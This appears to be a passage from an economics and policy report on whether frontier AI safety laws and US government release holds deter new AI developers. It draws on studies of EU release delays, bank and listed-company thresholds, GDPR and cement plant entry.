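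A review that covers only the most capable models could have the opposite effect, because it would delay the leaders and give followers another month to catch up.

### Delayed releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the AI policy research institute GovAI, has the best data on actual delays. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

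The researchers then used public sources to find the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed or blocked a release, but the act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months covered by the data, and enforcement began afterward.

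Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back more models from the EU. GovAI's researchers think this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If they are right, similar laws can cause very different delays depending on how officials apply them.

The delays became rarer over time, and the researchers offer two main explanations. Companies may have gained experience and built better compliance teams, in which case a newcomer would have to go through the same slow learning. Or regulators may have clarified the law, which would let a newcomer benefit from the answers that earlier companies had waited for. A newcomer's first European launch would help show which explanation is right, but the data contain no newcomers.

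All four companies are incumbents, so the study can't show how delays affect entrants. Entrants might wait longer because they have fewer lawyers, or less time because regulators pay more attention to famous companies. Meta had the highest share of releases delayed or withheld in the EU, about 26%, so size alone did not guarantee a quick launch. But Meta holds far more personal data than a start-up would, so its record may not be a good guide to smaller firms.

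The percentages also include delays of any length, and even a long delay can cost a company little revenue. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model, but European developers could use it through Anthropic's programming interface as soon as Americans could. If a model earns revenue for twelve months, the wait took up about a fifth of that time, but it affected only sales of the web version in Europe.

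The study measures delays relative to the American launch, so it would miss a hold that postponed a model everywhere. The American government began imposing such holds in 2026.

### Washington's informal approvals

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. The framework would let developers give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners," which would usually come before a public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyberattack capabilities. The order rules out any mandatory license. It also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if a review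 took too long.

The order has no revenue or compute threshold, so a start-up with no sales would be covered if its model scored high enough on the secret test. The start-up can ask the government whether a model is covered, but it can't work this out itself when it is raising money.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived late on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that other companies' public models could do the same things. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including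 Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare).

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale during those 19 days. At its August revenue rate of $65 billion a year, losing a tenth of its sales for that long would have cost it about $340 million. A start-up with only one model would have lost all its revenue over the same period. A small laboratory might also have depended on a few foreign researchers who could no longer use the model they had built.

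Later that month, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. It was the government's first request that an American company restrict a model before release (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The limited preview began on 26 June, and customers needed government clearance to take part (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). After the administration approved a wider launch, OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

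The hold lasted 13 days. For the $1 billion model in the earlier example, a hold of that length would cost at most $36 million, and less if the approved partners were paying customers. OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner argues that the result is a licensing system even though no single step created a license. In Conner's view, after the government had pulled Anthropic's models off the market, its request to OpenAI carried an implicit threat. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already called the order a de facto involuntary preapproval regime.

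A mandatory program would probably fail in court because, as the law and policy journal Just Security pointed out, the order cites no law that authorizes one. But that gives a developer little protection, since a lawsuit over a 13-day hold could take longer than the hold, and few companies would want a public fight with officials who will also review their next model.

### Does discretion favor firms with connections?

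The first two companies affected were incumbents, which counts against the idea that Washington's reviews protect incumbents as a group. But both episodes show how much a company may need access to senior officials. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries in the weeks before GPT-5.6's wide release. Few start-ups could get those meetings. AEI, a conservative think tank, published a commentary warning that a licensing regime could come to protect incumbents.

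Access to officials did not protect Anthropic, however. The company says it worked with the government for weeks before Fable's launch to test the model's safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) cites Politico's report that the June decision came out of a "whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and Anthropic's executives. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the directive was partly a way to hurt a company the administration disliked.

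If that is right, discretion favors companies on good terms with the administration, which aren't always the largest. OpenAI's easier treatment fits this explanation, but it could also reflect other differences: OpenAI's model had not yet launched, while officials believed that somebody had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model. Two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

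Incumbents have a clearer advantage in knowing the rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The order called for agencies to design the framework with AI developers, so the companies that took part probably know what it requires. A founder who didn't take part can't estimate how long a review will take. Founders of new banks after 2009 at least knew that close supervision would last seven years.

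The cost of this uncertainty depends on how likely a hold is and how long it could last. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that officials will block a $1 billion model for six months of its twelve-month life. The expected loss is $100 million, compared with about $83 million for a certain 30-day hold. In this example, an entrant would be better off with a published 30-day limit than with an unpublished policy that usually lets models through immediately.

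### Who could stop a model under the federal proposals

Two federal proposals would replace at least part of this practice with a written procedure. Both would let the government stop a model that creates an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. They differ on who decides and on whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.

| | Practice in June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
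|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials, case by case | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Is the model on sale during the dispute? | No | No | Yes, until the judge rules |
| Does the judge defer to the government? | Depends on the law officials use | Largely | No |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order that takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, which the Secretary must decide within 30 days, and the government must show adequate evidence. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, runs the hearing. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review the order until the Secretary issues a final one, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed with a new finding. A court can then overturn it only on limited grounds, such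 as being arbitrary.

A provisional order that lasted its full term would cost the $1 billion model up to $123 million, and a final order after it could raise the total to $370 million. But such orders should be rare. If a developer thinks there is a 2% chance of a 45-day order, the expected cost is about $2.5 million, compared with about $80 million for a routine 30-day hold. An emergency power with a high threshold therefore deters much less entry than a short review of every model, unless officials use it often or for other purposes.

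Anthropic's draft would make the government go to court before blocking a model. Hashim notes that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer and its users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A start-up would need good lawyers but could keep earning during the case, so this procedure is easier on entrants than the FRONTIER Act's.

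Waiting for a court is also riskier for the public, since a dangerous model could stay available until the judge rules. Anthropic's Cimino defended the court's role by comparing it to how urgent workplace and chemical hazards are handled, but accepted that the legal bar must not be so high that the process is unusable. Mowshowitz replied that frontier models can cause irreversible harm, so the government should take the model down first and argue the case afterward. He added that even workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without notifying the employer.

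A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let a different department, Homeland Security, order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would also require the companies to build the technical means to do so, which is mostly a fixed cost.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would clearly prevent another directive like the one in June. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still try to restrict one on other grounds, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending models, but Cimino said it would not replace export controls, which the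 government used to stop Fable and Mythos.

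## Comparing firms across thresholds and before and after a law

Economists can rarely run experiments on laws, so they compare firms instead. Bunching studies check whether unusually many firms are just below the size at which a rule begins, because firms that deliberately stay below the threshold must expect the rule to cost them something. Difference-in-differences studies compare the change among firms a rule covers with the change among similar firms it doesn't cover. Researchers have used these designs to study listed companies, banks and the technology firms affected by Europe's privacy law.

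### How a cluster below a line becomes a cost estimate

American listed companies face stricter reporting rules once their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, passes certain thresholds. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) studied three of these thresholds using the floats of a few thousand listed firms from 1994 to 2018. In the years when a threshold applied, more firms than usual had floats just below it and fewer had floats just above it. They found no such cluster in other years, or at sizes where no rule began.

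A firm slightly over a line can escape the rule by shrinking its float. Firms mostly did this by paying out cash to shareholders and borrowing to replace it, which left them with more debt than they would otherwise choose. Shrinking to $75 million costs little for a firm at $76 million and a lot for one at $150 million, so a firm somewhere in between would be equally well off shrinking or complying. For that marginal firm, the cost of the extra debt equals the cost of the rule, which means we can measure compliance costs by finding the firm and working out what its extra debt costs.

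The size of the cluster reveals where the marginal firm is. Suppose there would normally be ten firms for every $1 million of float, and every firm between $75 million and $95 million shrinks to just under a $75 million line. A running total of firms, counted from the smallest upward, is then 200 too high at $75 million. The excess falls steadily to zero at $95 million, so on a graph it forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 200 × 20 = 2,000. Researchers start with the area A and the normal density of firms f, and work backward:

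distance = √(2A/f) = √(2 × 2,000/10) = 20.

The marginal firm is therefore $20 million above the line. Real clusters are blurrier because companies can't control their share prices exactly, but the area can still be measured. The method also allows for firms that don't respond. The last step uses an existing estimate of how much excess debt costs a company.

| Line in public float | Years studied | What begins above the line | Marginal firm's float without the rule | Yearly cost to that firm |
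|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | Outside audit of internal controls, faster reports | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | Full reporting and audit duties for newly listed firms | $838 million | $713,000 |

These figures come from the 2022 draft. The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), puts the rules' total cost at 4.3% of the median listed company's market value, or 2.1% to 6.3% under other assumptions. All of these are net costs, so if stricter reporting also helps a company raise money more cheaply, the cluster and the estimate both shrink.

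To apply their results to firms far from the thresholds, Ewens and colleagues estimated how compliance costs grow with firm size. Audit fees and a government survey gave elasticities of 0.41 to 0.46, so a company ten times larger pays less than three times as much. These elasticities are well below the 0.7 to 0.8 for community banks and well above the 0.15 built into The Future Society's assumptions about AI. They may be the best available guide to how the costs of complying with the California and Illinois laws scale, because the work those laws require is more like writing disclosures and paying an outside auditor than like a bank's loan-by-loan compliance.

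Ewens and colleagues then asked whether these costs explain why so few American companies go public, which is a kind of entry into a regulated market. Using data on 21,066 private firms backed by venture capital, they found that removing all the estimated costs would raise the share going public each year after 2000 from 0.95% to 1.4%. That is an increase of almost half, but it accounts for only 7.4% of the fall since the 1990s, which implies that about 7% a year used to go public.

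Removing only the costs of the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act would raise the share to just 0.96%, because many of the firms that might have gone public were small enough to be exempt. The costs also had little effect on whether listed companies went private. Ewens and colleagues suggest that these companies had already sunk much of the cost by then, as an AI incumbent would have.

### One law, three estimates

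The Dodd-Frank Act subjects banks to extra rules once they pass $10 billion in assets, including yearly stress tests and a cap on debit-card fees. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, mentioned anecdotes about banks staying under the line or waiting to cross it until they could do so through a big merger. Alvero and colleagues measured the avoidance and found that the ratio of banks with $10–11 billion in assets to banks with $9–10 billion fell from 1.09 before the act to 0.42 afterward.

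They treat the rule as a tax that takes a fraction τ of a bank's profit. If x is the natural logarithm of the marginal bank's size divided by the size at the line, then

τ ≈ 1 − (1 + x)e^(−x).

A marginal bank of $11 billion gives x = 0.095 and τ = 0.43%, close to their estimate of 0.41%. The formula also shows how a small cost can produce a large cluster. A bank that shrinks from $11 billion to $10 billion gives up 9% of its assets but only about 0.4% of its profit, because a bank near its most profitable size earns very little on the last billion. At the sample's average profit of 1.6% of assets, the rules cost an $11 billion bank about $0.7 million a year.

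There is good evidence that the cluster results from the rules. The researchers found no similar cluster at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no duties begin, and the estimated cost at the $10 billion line fell by about half after Congress relaxed the act in 2018.

Estimates for the same law vary widely by method. One survey of bankers put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 1.8% of profits and another at 9.9%, several times the bunching estimate. Alvero and colleagues also used difference-in-differences to compare banks that were above $10 billion in 2010 with smaller ones between 2003 and 2018. They found no significant extra spending on lawyers, data processing, auditors or staff at the larger banks. This doesn't show that the rules cost nothing, because a requirement to hold more capital is costly without appearing as an expense, and a bank that shrank to avoid the rules still counts as covered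 in the comparison.

The researchers' model also predicts that these duties would eventually reduce the number of banks in the country by 0.18%. The prediction covers only rules that begin at $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, which hardly matter to someone founding a bank. At the average growth rate in the sample, a new bank with $250 million in assets would take about 50 years to reach $10 billion. A successful AI developer could go from its first sale to $500 million in revenue within a few years, so a distant threshold should matter more to its investors than to a new bank's.

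### Europe's privacy law as a test case

The EU passed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts what companies can do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Several groups of economists have studied whether it reduced entry or increased concentration.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, used a real comparison group. They tracked investment in young technology companies in Europe, the United States and the rest of the world. The estimate in such a study is

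effect = (Europe after − Europe before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

Suppose that after Europe passes a law, its deals fall from 100 a month to 80, while America's fall from 100 to 95. The law's estimated effect is −15 deals a month, because America's decline suggests that Europe would have lost five anyway. This estimate is valid only if the two regions would have followed the same trend without the law.

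The study found that European ventures attracted fewer deals and less money than their counterparts after 2018. The effects were much smaller between the law's passage and its start. Newer companies and those that relied on data suffered most. The size of the drop is less certain. A press release on the early results, carried by PR Newswire, reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, which together would halve the total raised. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported that the published study found a 36% drop in investment. According to INFORMS, the journal's publisher, the data ended less than a year after the law took effect, so the drop may have been temporary.

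The comparison can also overstate the damage in Europe if investors move their money to America. Suppose each region starts with 100 deals a month, then Europe loses 20 and ten of them go to American companies instead. Europe falls to 80 and America rises to 110, so the formula gives −30, although Europe lost only 20 and the world lost ten. But American companies with European customers have to follow the GDPR too, and if that cost America some deals, the comparison would understate the damage in Europe.

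### When every firm is covered

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left around the time GDPR took effect. Entry of new apps then fell by 47.2%. They tried to form a comparison group based on where developers lived. Within a year, 42.1% of European-made apps disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. The usual comparison between the two groups would suggest that the law had roughly no effect.

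The economists conclude instead that the law changed behavior everywhere, so that "the world lacks untreated regions." The data are equally consistent with some other event that affected every developer at once. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) proposes Google's removal of outdated and low-quality apps, which was under way at the time. The number of apps on Google's store began to drop almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always cleared out old apps, lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, roughly the rate at which it had been shrinking before.

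Janßen and colleagues report that 29.7% of apps asking for sensitive permissions left within a quarter, against 15.6% of other apps. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because Google was also removing apps that handled personal data without a privacy policy. Their evidence on entry is stronger, because the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's removals can't explain. But entry had started falling before the law took effect, perhaps because developers who knew it was coming held back early, or because entry was already declining for other reasons.

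Their study also found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations within a given time fell by 40%, nearly as much as entry overall. The law therefore deterred apps that would have succeeded as well as weak ones, apparently because developers couldn't tell in advance which were which. If AI investors can't tell either, a rule that deters one marginal developer in ten would also prevent close to one in ten future successes.

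Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied concentration rather than entry. They scanned 27,303 websites 14 times in 2018 and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the law took effect, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares, rose from 146 to 171. Sites tended to keep the largest suppliers. When a site had used both Google's advertising service and a rival's and dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

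This route to entrenchment differs from the fixed-cost argument because the large suppliers gained from their customers' choices, not from lower compliance costs per sale. Something similar could happen in AI if a hospital or bank felt safer buying from a developer that had published a safety framework and passed an audit. Small developers exempt from the law would then lose customers because of the exemption.

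By the end of 2018, overall supplier numbers and concentration had returned to their starting levels, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have relaxed. A study that ended in June would have found that privacy law entrenched Google, while one that looked only at December would have found almost no effect. Johnson and colleagues also had only one scan from before the law and no valid control group. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that sites aimed at people outside the EU also cut their suppliers, so those sites can't serve as an unaffected control group.

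The GDPR is a poor guide to how much a frontier safety law would reduce entry. It covers huge numbers of small firms, including app developers, for whom a modest compliance bill can exceed all their other costs. Many apps earn next to nothing, so even a small cost makes many of them unprofitable. Frontier laws cover a handful of companies with expensive products and uncertain, widely spread profits. The GDPR also cut revenue. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising said they earned less afterward. In the entry condition, the GDPR therefore lowered V as well as raising F, while a duty to publish a safety framework mainly raises F.

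The two kinds of law share features that make their effects hard to measure. They apply to a product wherever its customers are, they were public long before they took effect, and they started with vague duties and little enforcement.

### Looking for clusters of AI developers

Bunching is hard to study at the $500 million revenue threshold because hardly any AI developers are near it, though the many thresholds in frontier AI laws seem to suit the method. Alvero and colleagues had data on about 500 banks in each quarter. Suppose ten AI developers have revenues between $250 million and $1 billion, spread evenly in percentage terms. We would expect about 0.8 of them between $450 million and $500 million, and 0.7 between $500 million and $550 million. If California's law drove every developer out of the upper band, the expected count there would fall from 0.7 to zero, a change too small to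 distinguish from chance.

The compute lines are more promising, since each developer trains several models and can adjust compute more easily than revenue. Ewens and colleagues studied float instead of revenue at the $700 million line because firms can adjust float more easily. But only about 33 models had exceeded the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and outsiders have to estimate the training compute for many of them. If those estimates are off by up to a factor of two in either direction, a run that stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 could appear anywhere from 4.8 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25, and nearly half of the models that stopped just short of the line would appear to be above it.

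Developers' own figures would be more precise but less trustworthy. A company that wants to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties can train a smaller model, or it can leave some of the computation, such as generating synthetic data, out of its total. Both produce a cluster of models below the threshold, but the second is not evidence of what compliance costs. Listed companies behaved similarly. In years when a threshold applied, firms just under it were more likely to release bad news in the quarter when regulators measured their float.

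Even a clear cluster of models just below a threshold would be hard to convert into a compliance cost in dollars. Ewens and colleagues could use existing estimates of the cost of excess debt, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much profit a developer loses by training on 10% less compute. If staying below the threshold costs almost nothing, as it did for the banks, a conspicuous cluster at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could appear even if compliance costs were quite small. Measuring the cluster also requires a baseline, which the years without a threshold supplied for listed companies. The scale of AI training changes so quickly that the 2024 distribution is a poor guide to what 2027 would have looked like without a law.

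### Five new firms a year

A direct before-and-after count of new frontier developers runs into a more basic obstacle. Suppose five firms a year start training frontier models, and a law cuts that to 2.5. Researchers usually want a study with at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, in either direction, and at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. If firms enter independently of one another, the variance of the yearly count equals its average, and the number of years needed on each side of the law is

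n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 + 2.5) / (5 − 2.5)² = 7.84 × 7.5 / 6.25 ≈ 9.4.

An exact calculation, which doesn't approximate the counts with a bell curve, gives about ten years on each side of the law. A study of SB 53 would therefore need data from 2016, two years before the first release in GovAI's record of language models, until about 2035.

The table applies the formula to outcomes that occur more often.

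| Events per year before the law | Years needed on each side to detect a 50% fall | Years needed to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4 | 71 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Adding a comparison group helps separate the law's effect from shocks that hit both groups, but it makes the shortage of data worse because the comparison group's count also varies by chance. If that group also has five entrants a year and the law doesn't affect it, detecting the same halving takes about 16 years of data before the law and 16 years after.

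Researchers won't wait that long, and a short study could easily mislead. Say 15 firms enter in the three years before a law and eight in the three years after. The best estimate is that entry fell by 47%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 77% to a rise of 26%. Researchers could truthfully report that the law had no statistically significant effect, and readers would probably take that to mean it had none. After three years, a study could reliably detect only a fall of about 80% or more.

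### Finding firms the law doesn't touch

As with the GDPR, researchers can't use location to find a comparison group for AI laws. A developer in Toronto or Shanghai that sells its model in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris. Developers that avoid the European and American markets are too different from the rest to show what would have happened without the laws.

Comparing developers above and below a size threshold is more practical, but falling compute prices affect the two groups differently. Suppose cheaper chips alone would raise the number of new small-model developers by 40% and new large-model developers by 10%. Using small developers as the comparison group would then make the law appear to have cut entry among large ones by 30 percentage points, even if it had no effect. Small developers may also gain when a law burdens their larger rivals, which would further exaggerate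 its apparent effect.

Founders and investors may react to a law before it takes effect, which makes it unclear when the "before" period ends. Newsom signed SB 53 three months before it took effect, and California had debated a stricter bill in 2024. A founder deterred by the prospect of regulation might have given up in 2025, which would lower the "before" count and make the law look harmless. Jia and colleagues found that most of the damage came after the GDPR took effect, even though investors had two years' warning. This suggests that investors don't always react early, though these ones may have expected weak enforcement.

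Other rules also keep arriving. The start of SB 53, the June executive order, EU enforcement and the New York and Illinois laws all fall within a year, with no more than five months between one and the next. If five firms enter a year, at most about two would enter in any of those gaps.

### Outcomes with more observations

The most promising comparison uses models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which trigger systemic-risk duties only in Europe. Researchers could measure how much later each model reaches European customers than American ones, then check whether that gap grew after EU enforcement began in August 2026, and whether it grew more than for models below 10^25 FLOP. Because each model serves as its own control, anything that delays it equally in both places, such as a chip shortage, would cancel out.

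If the baseline is GovAI's figure of 11% of releases delayed or withheld in the EU, detecting a rise to 22% would take about 175 covered releases on each side of the enforcement date, which is probably more than exist. Detecting a rise to 40% would take only about 32 on each side. This design measures delay, which makes entering the European market more expensive, but it doesn't measure entry itself.

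Releases from one developer also tend to be correlated, because the same lawyers and managers decide on all of them. If ten developers release 20 models each, and the correlation within each developer is 0.2, the 200 releases provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. The waiting times for model releases are therefore several times longer than the table implies.

Funding rounds are less tightly linked, and they respond sooner, since investors decide before a developer trains anything. A study could compare start-ups that plan to train large models with start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Both depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI, but only the first group expects to reach the compute thresholds. The comparison would still suffer from deals moving between groups, because a founder deterred from training a model may build on someone else's instead.

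Job advertisements would show the burden of the rules more directly. Following Trebbi and colleagues, researchers could count openings for safety evaluators, auditors and compliance lawyers at developers approaching each threshold. If a developer with 200 staff advertised for ten such people soon after passing $500 million in revenue, those advertisements would help replace the guesses about compliance costs. Hiring data can't show whether anyone stayed out of the market.

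Comparing the sizes of training runs can show responses to a threshold that counting firms would not. A developer that cuts a planned run from 2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay under a 10^25 threshold still counts as an entrant, but it may have given up competing with the leaders.

Researchers could also ask the people who decided not to enter. One in 11 German app developers in Janßen and colleagues' survey said they had built an app and then chosen not to launch it because of the GDPR, though the survey reached only developers who were still in business. For frontier AI, venture-capital firms keep records of the companies they turned down. A researcher with access to those records could check how often compliance costs came up, how high investors expected those costs to be, and whether the founders found money elsewhere.

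## Modelling entry when rules and compute costs rise together

In a structural model of entry, economists assume that firms enter when they expect to profit, then infer firms' costs from which ones entered. They can then simulate the same market with one of those costs removed. For frontier AI, this would give an estimate of how many developers would have started if compute had cost just as much but the laws had not existed, or the other way around. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumptions about how firms decide.

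### How many people support a second doctor

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, estimated how many customers it takes to support one firm, two firms and so on, without data on any firm's costs. They picked 202 isolated American towns, each at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people or more, and counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in each.

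Let F be a dentist's yearly fixed cost and m the yearly margin earned per resident. The smallest town that can support one dentist then has

S = F/m

residents. With invented figures of $100,000 and $50, S is 2,000. A rule that added $20,000 a year to the fixed cost would raise S to 2,400, and towns with 2,000 to 2,400 people would have no dentist. A researcher could therefore work out the rule's cost from the size of the towns that go without, even if no dentist ever reported it.

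In Bresnahan and Reiss's data, a town needed about 500 people to support a druggist or a tire dealer and 700 to 900 to support a doctor or a dentist. In one version of the estimates, a town with two doctors needed about twice as many residents per doctor as a town with one. So if 900 people can support one doctor, it takes about 3,600 to support two. A third doctor raised the number needed per doctor by another 10%, and a fourth didn't raise it further. Bresnahan and Reiss think the doctors had similar costs, so the likely explanation is that competition from a second doctor pushes prices down, and each doctor then needs more patients to break even.

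"Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets" compared prices collected by phoning tire dealers. Tires cost about 8% less in towns with five dealers than in towns with one, and another 20% less in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had hundreds. If AI followed the same pattern, a law that deterred the sixth developer would raise prices much less than one that deterred the second. The Bay Area prices suggest that later entrants still lower prices when there are many of them.

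Bresnahan and Reiss compared 202 separate towns, but frontier AI is close to a single world market, so a researcher has to compare years, places and types of firm instead. Bresnahan and Reiss also could not separate fixed costs from sunk ones, or tell whether later entrants were less efficient or faced barriers to entry. A study that follows an industry through a change in the law can better separate the two kinds of cost.

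### Cement plants that nobody built

Stephen Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied American cement makers before and after the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Cement is expensive to move, so the country divides into 27 regional markets, typically with about four plants each.

The amendments required every plant to get an operating permit, and new plants also had to pass an extra round of environmental testing, which the industry estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million. The case is useful because regulators took 12 years to finalize the new emission limits, and in the meantime the law raised the cost of entry without changing the cost of making a ton of cement.

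Ryan's method has three steps:

1. Describe what firms did. For each market and year from 1980 to 1998, Ryan estimated how the chances of entry, exit and expansion depended on a plant's own capacity, its rivals' capacity and whether the year was after 1990.
2. Find the costs that would make this behavior sensible. If firms rarely expanded when expansion looked profitable, for example, then expanding must have cost more than it seemed.
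3. Simulate the market with the new entry costs and again with the old ones, keeping everything else the same.

For entry, the second step compares the value of a new plant with how often firms built one. Suppose a new plant would be worth $50 million after construction costs. Ryan's estimates imply that before 1990 a potential entrant had a 9.6% chance of facing other entry costs low enough to make the plant worth building. After 1990 the chance was 3.8%. Repeating the comparison across many market conditions gives the whole distribution of entry costs.

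Entries fell from 15 before the amendments to four afterward. The average sunk cost of entry rose by 22%, from $183 million to $223 million, while the cost of adding capacity hardly changed.

Ryan then simulated 200 years in a market with two existing plants and room for four. With the higher entry costs, the market had four firms in 78 of those years instead of 132. Cement cost about $1.44 a ton more, on a price of roughly $67, and buyers lost about $63 million in total. The largest incumbent's profit rose by $33 million, or 6%, but the margin of error includes no gain. In a market that started empty, producers as a group lost money because they all had to pay the higher entry cost.

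A study of operating costs would have missed nearly all of this. It would have found that permits left incumbents a few million dollars worse off and that production costs were unchanged. Adams and Gramlich similarly found that banks' running costs stayed flat after the financial crisis, but the cement case is a reason not to be too reassured by that.

The weak point is that the estimated entry cost includes the effects of everything the model leaves out. Ryan compares years before and after 1990 in every market at once, as the bank studies did with 2010, so any other change that discouraged new plants would look like a higher entry cost. For example, imports more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1998, partly because firms chose to import cement instead of building plants. Plant closures also fell from 51 to six, which could be because entry became harder or because the industry had already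 shut its worst plants in the 1980s.

The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on 19 entries. The estimated rise in entry costs is about $44 million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $2 million to $85 million, which includes the industry's own figure of $5 million to $10 million. If the true figure is near $44 million, most of the cost was probably delay and uncertainty about permits, which an engineer's estimate would leave out.

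### The same model for frontier AI

In the AI version, the entry condition V ≥ K + F becomes

V(D, N) − p × Q − F + u ≥ 0.

V now depends on customer demand D and the number of rivals N. K is now only the compute bill, which is the price of a FLOP, p, times the number of FLOPs the firm needs, Q. The new term, u, covers what the firm knows about itself but a researcher can't see, such as the quality of its team. Each part of the model needs its own data.

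- **Potential entrants.** The researcher has to list the organizations that could have entered, including those that didn't. One workable definition is anyone who has trained a language model above 10^24 FLOP or raised $100 million to train one.
- **Compute cost by year and place.** Rental prices give p. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, worked out what export rules mean for each Nvidia chip in their data, which helps show what a firm in a given country could buy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) tracks large systems by country, but its data cover only 10% to 20% of China's computing power.
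- **Compliance cost by legal regime.** F needs a separate estimate for each combination of laws a firm could face.
- **Demand and rivals.** Both change within months, so yearly averages would be too coarse.

The next table uses invented numbers to show what the simulation step would produce. There are 50 potential entrants a year, and the typical one expects to fall $640 million short of breaking even. The unseen term u varies between firms with a standard deviation of $500 million, so about one in ten enters anyway.

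| Cost of the rule | Entrants a year, compute bill unchanged | Entrants a year, compute bill $300 million higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| $20 million | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| $200 million | 2.3 | 0.6 |

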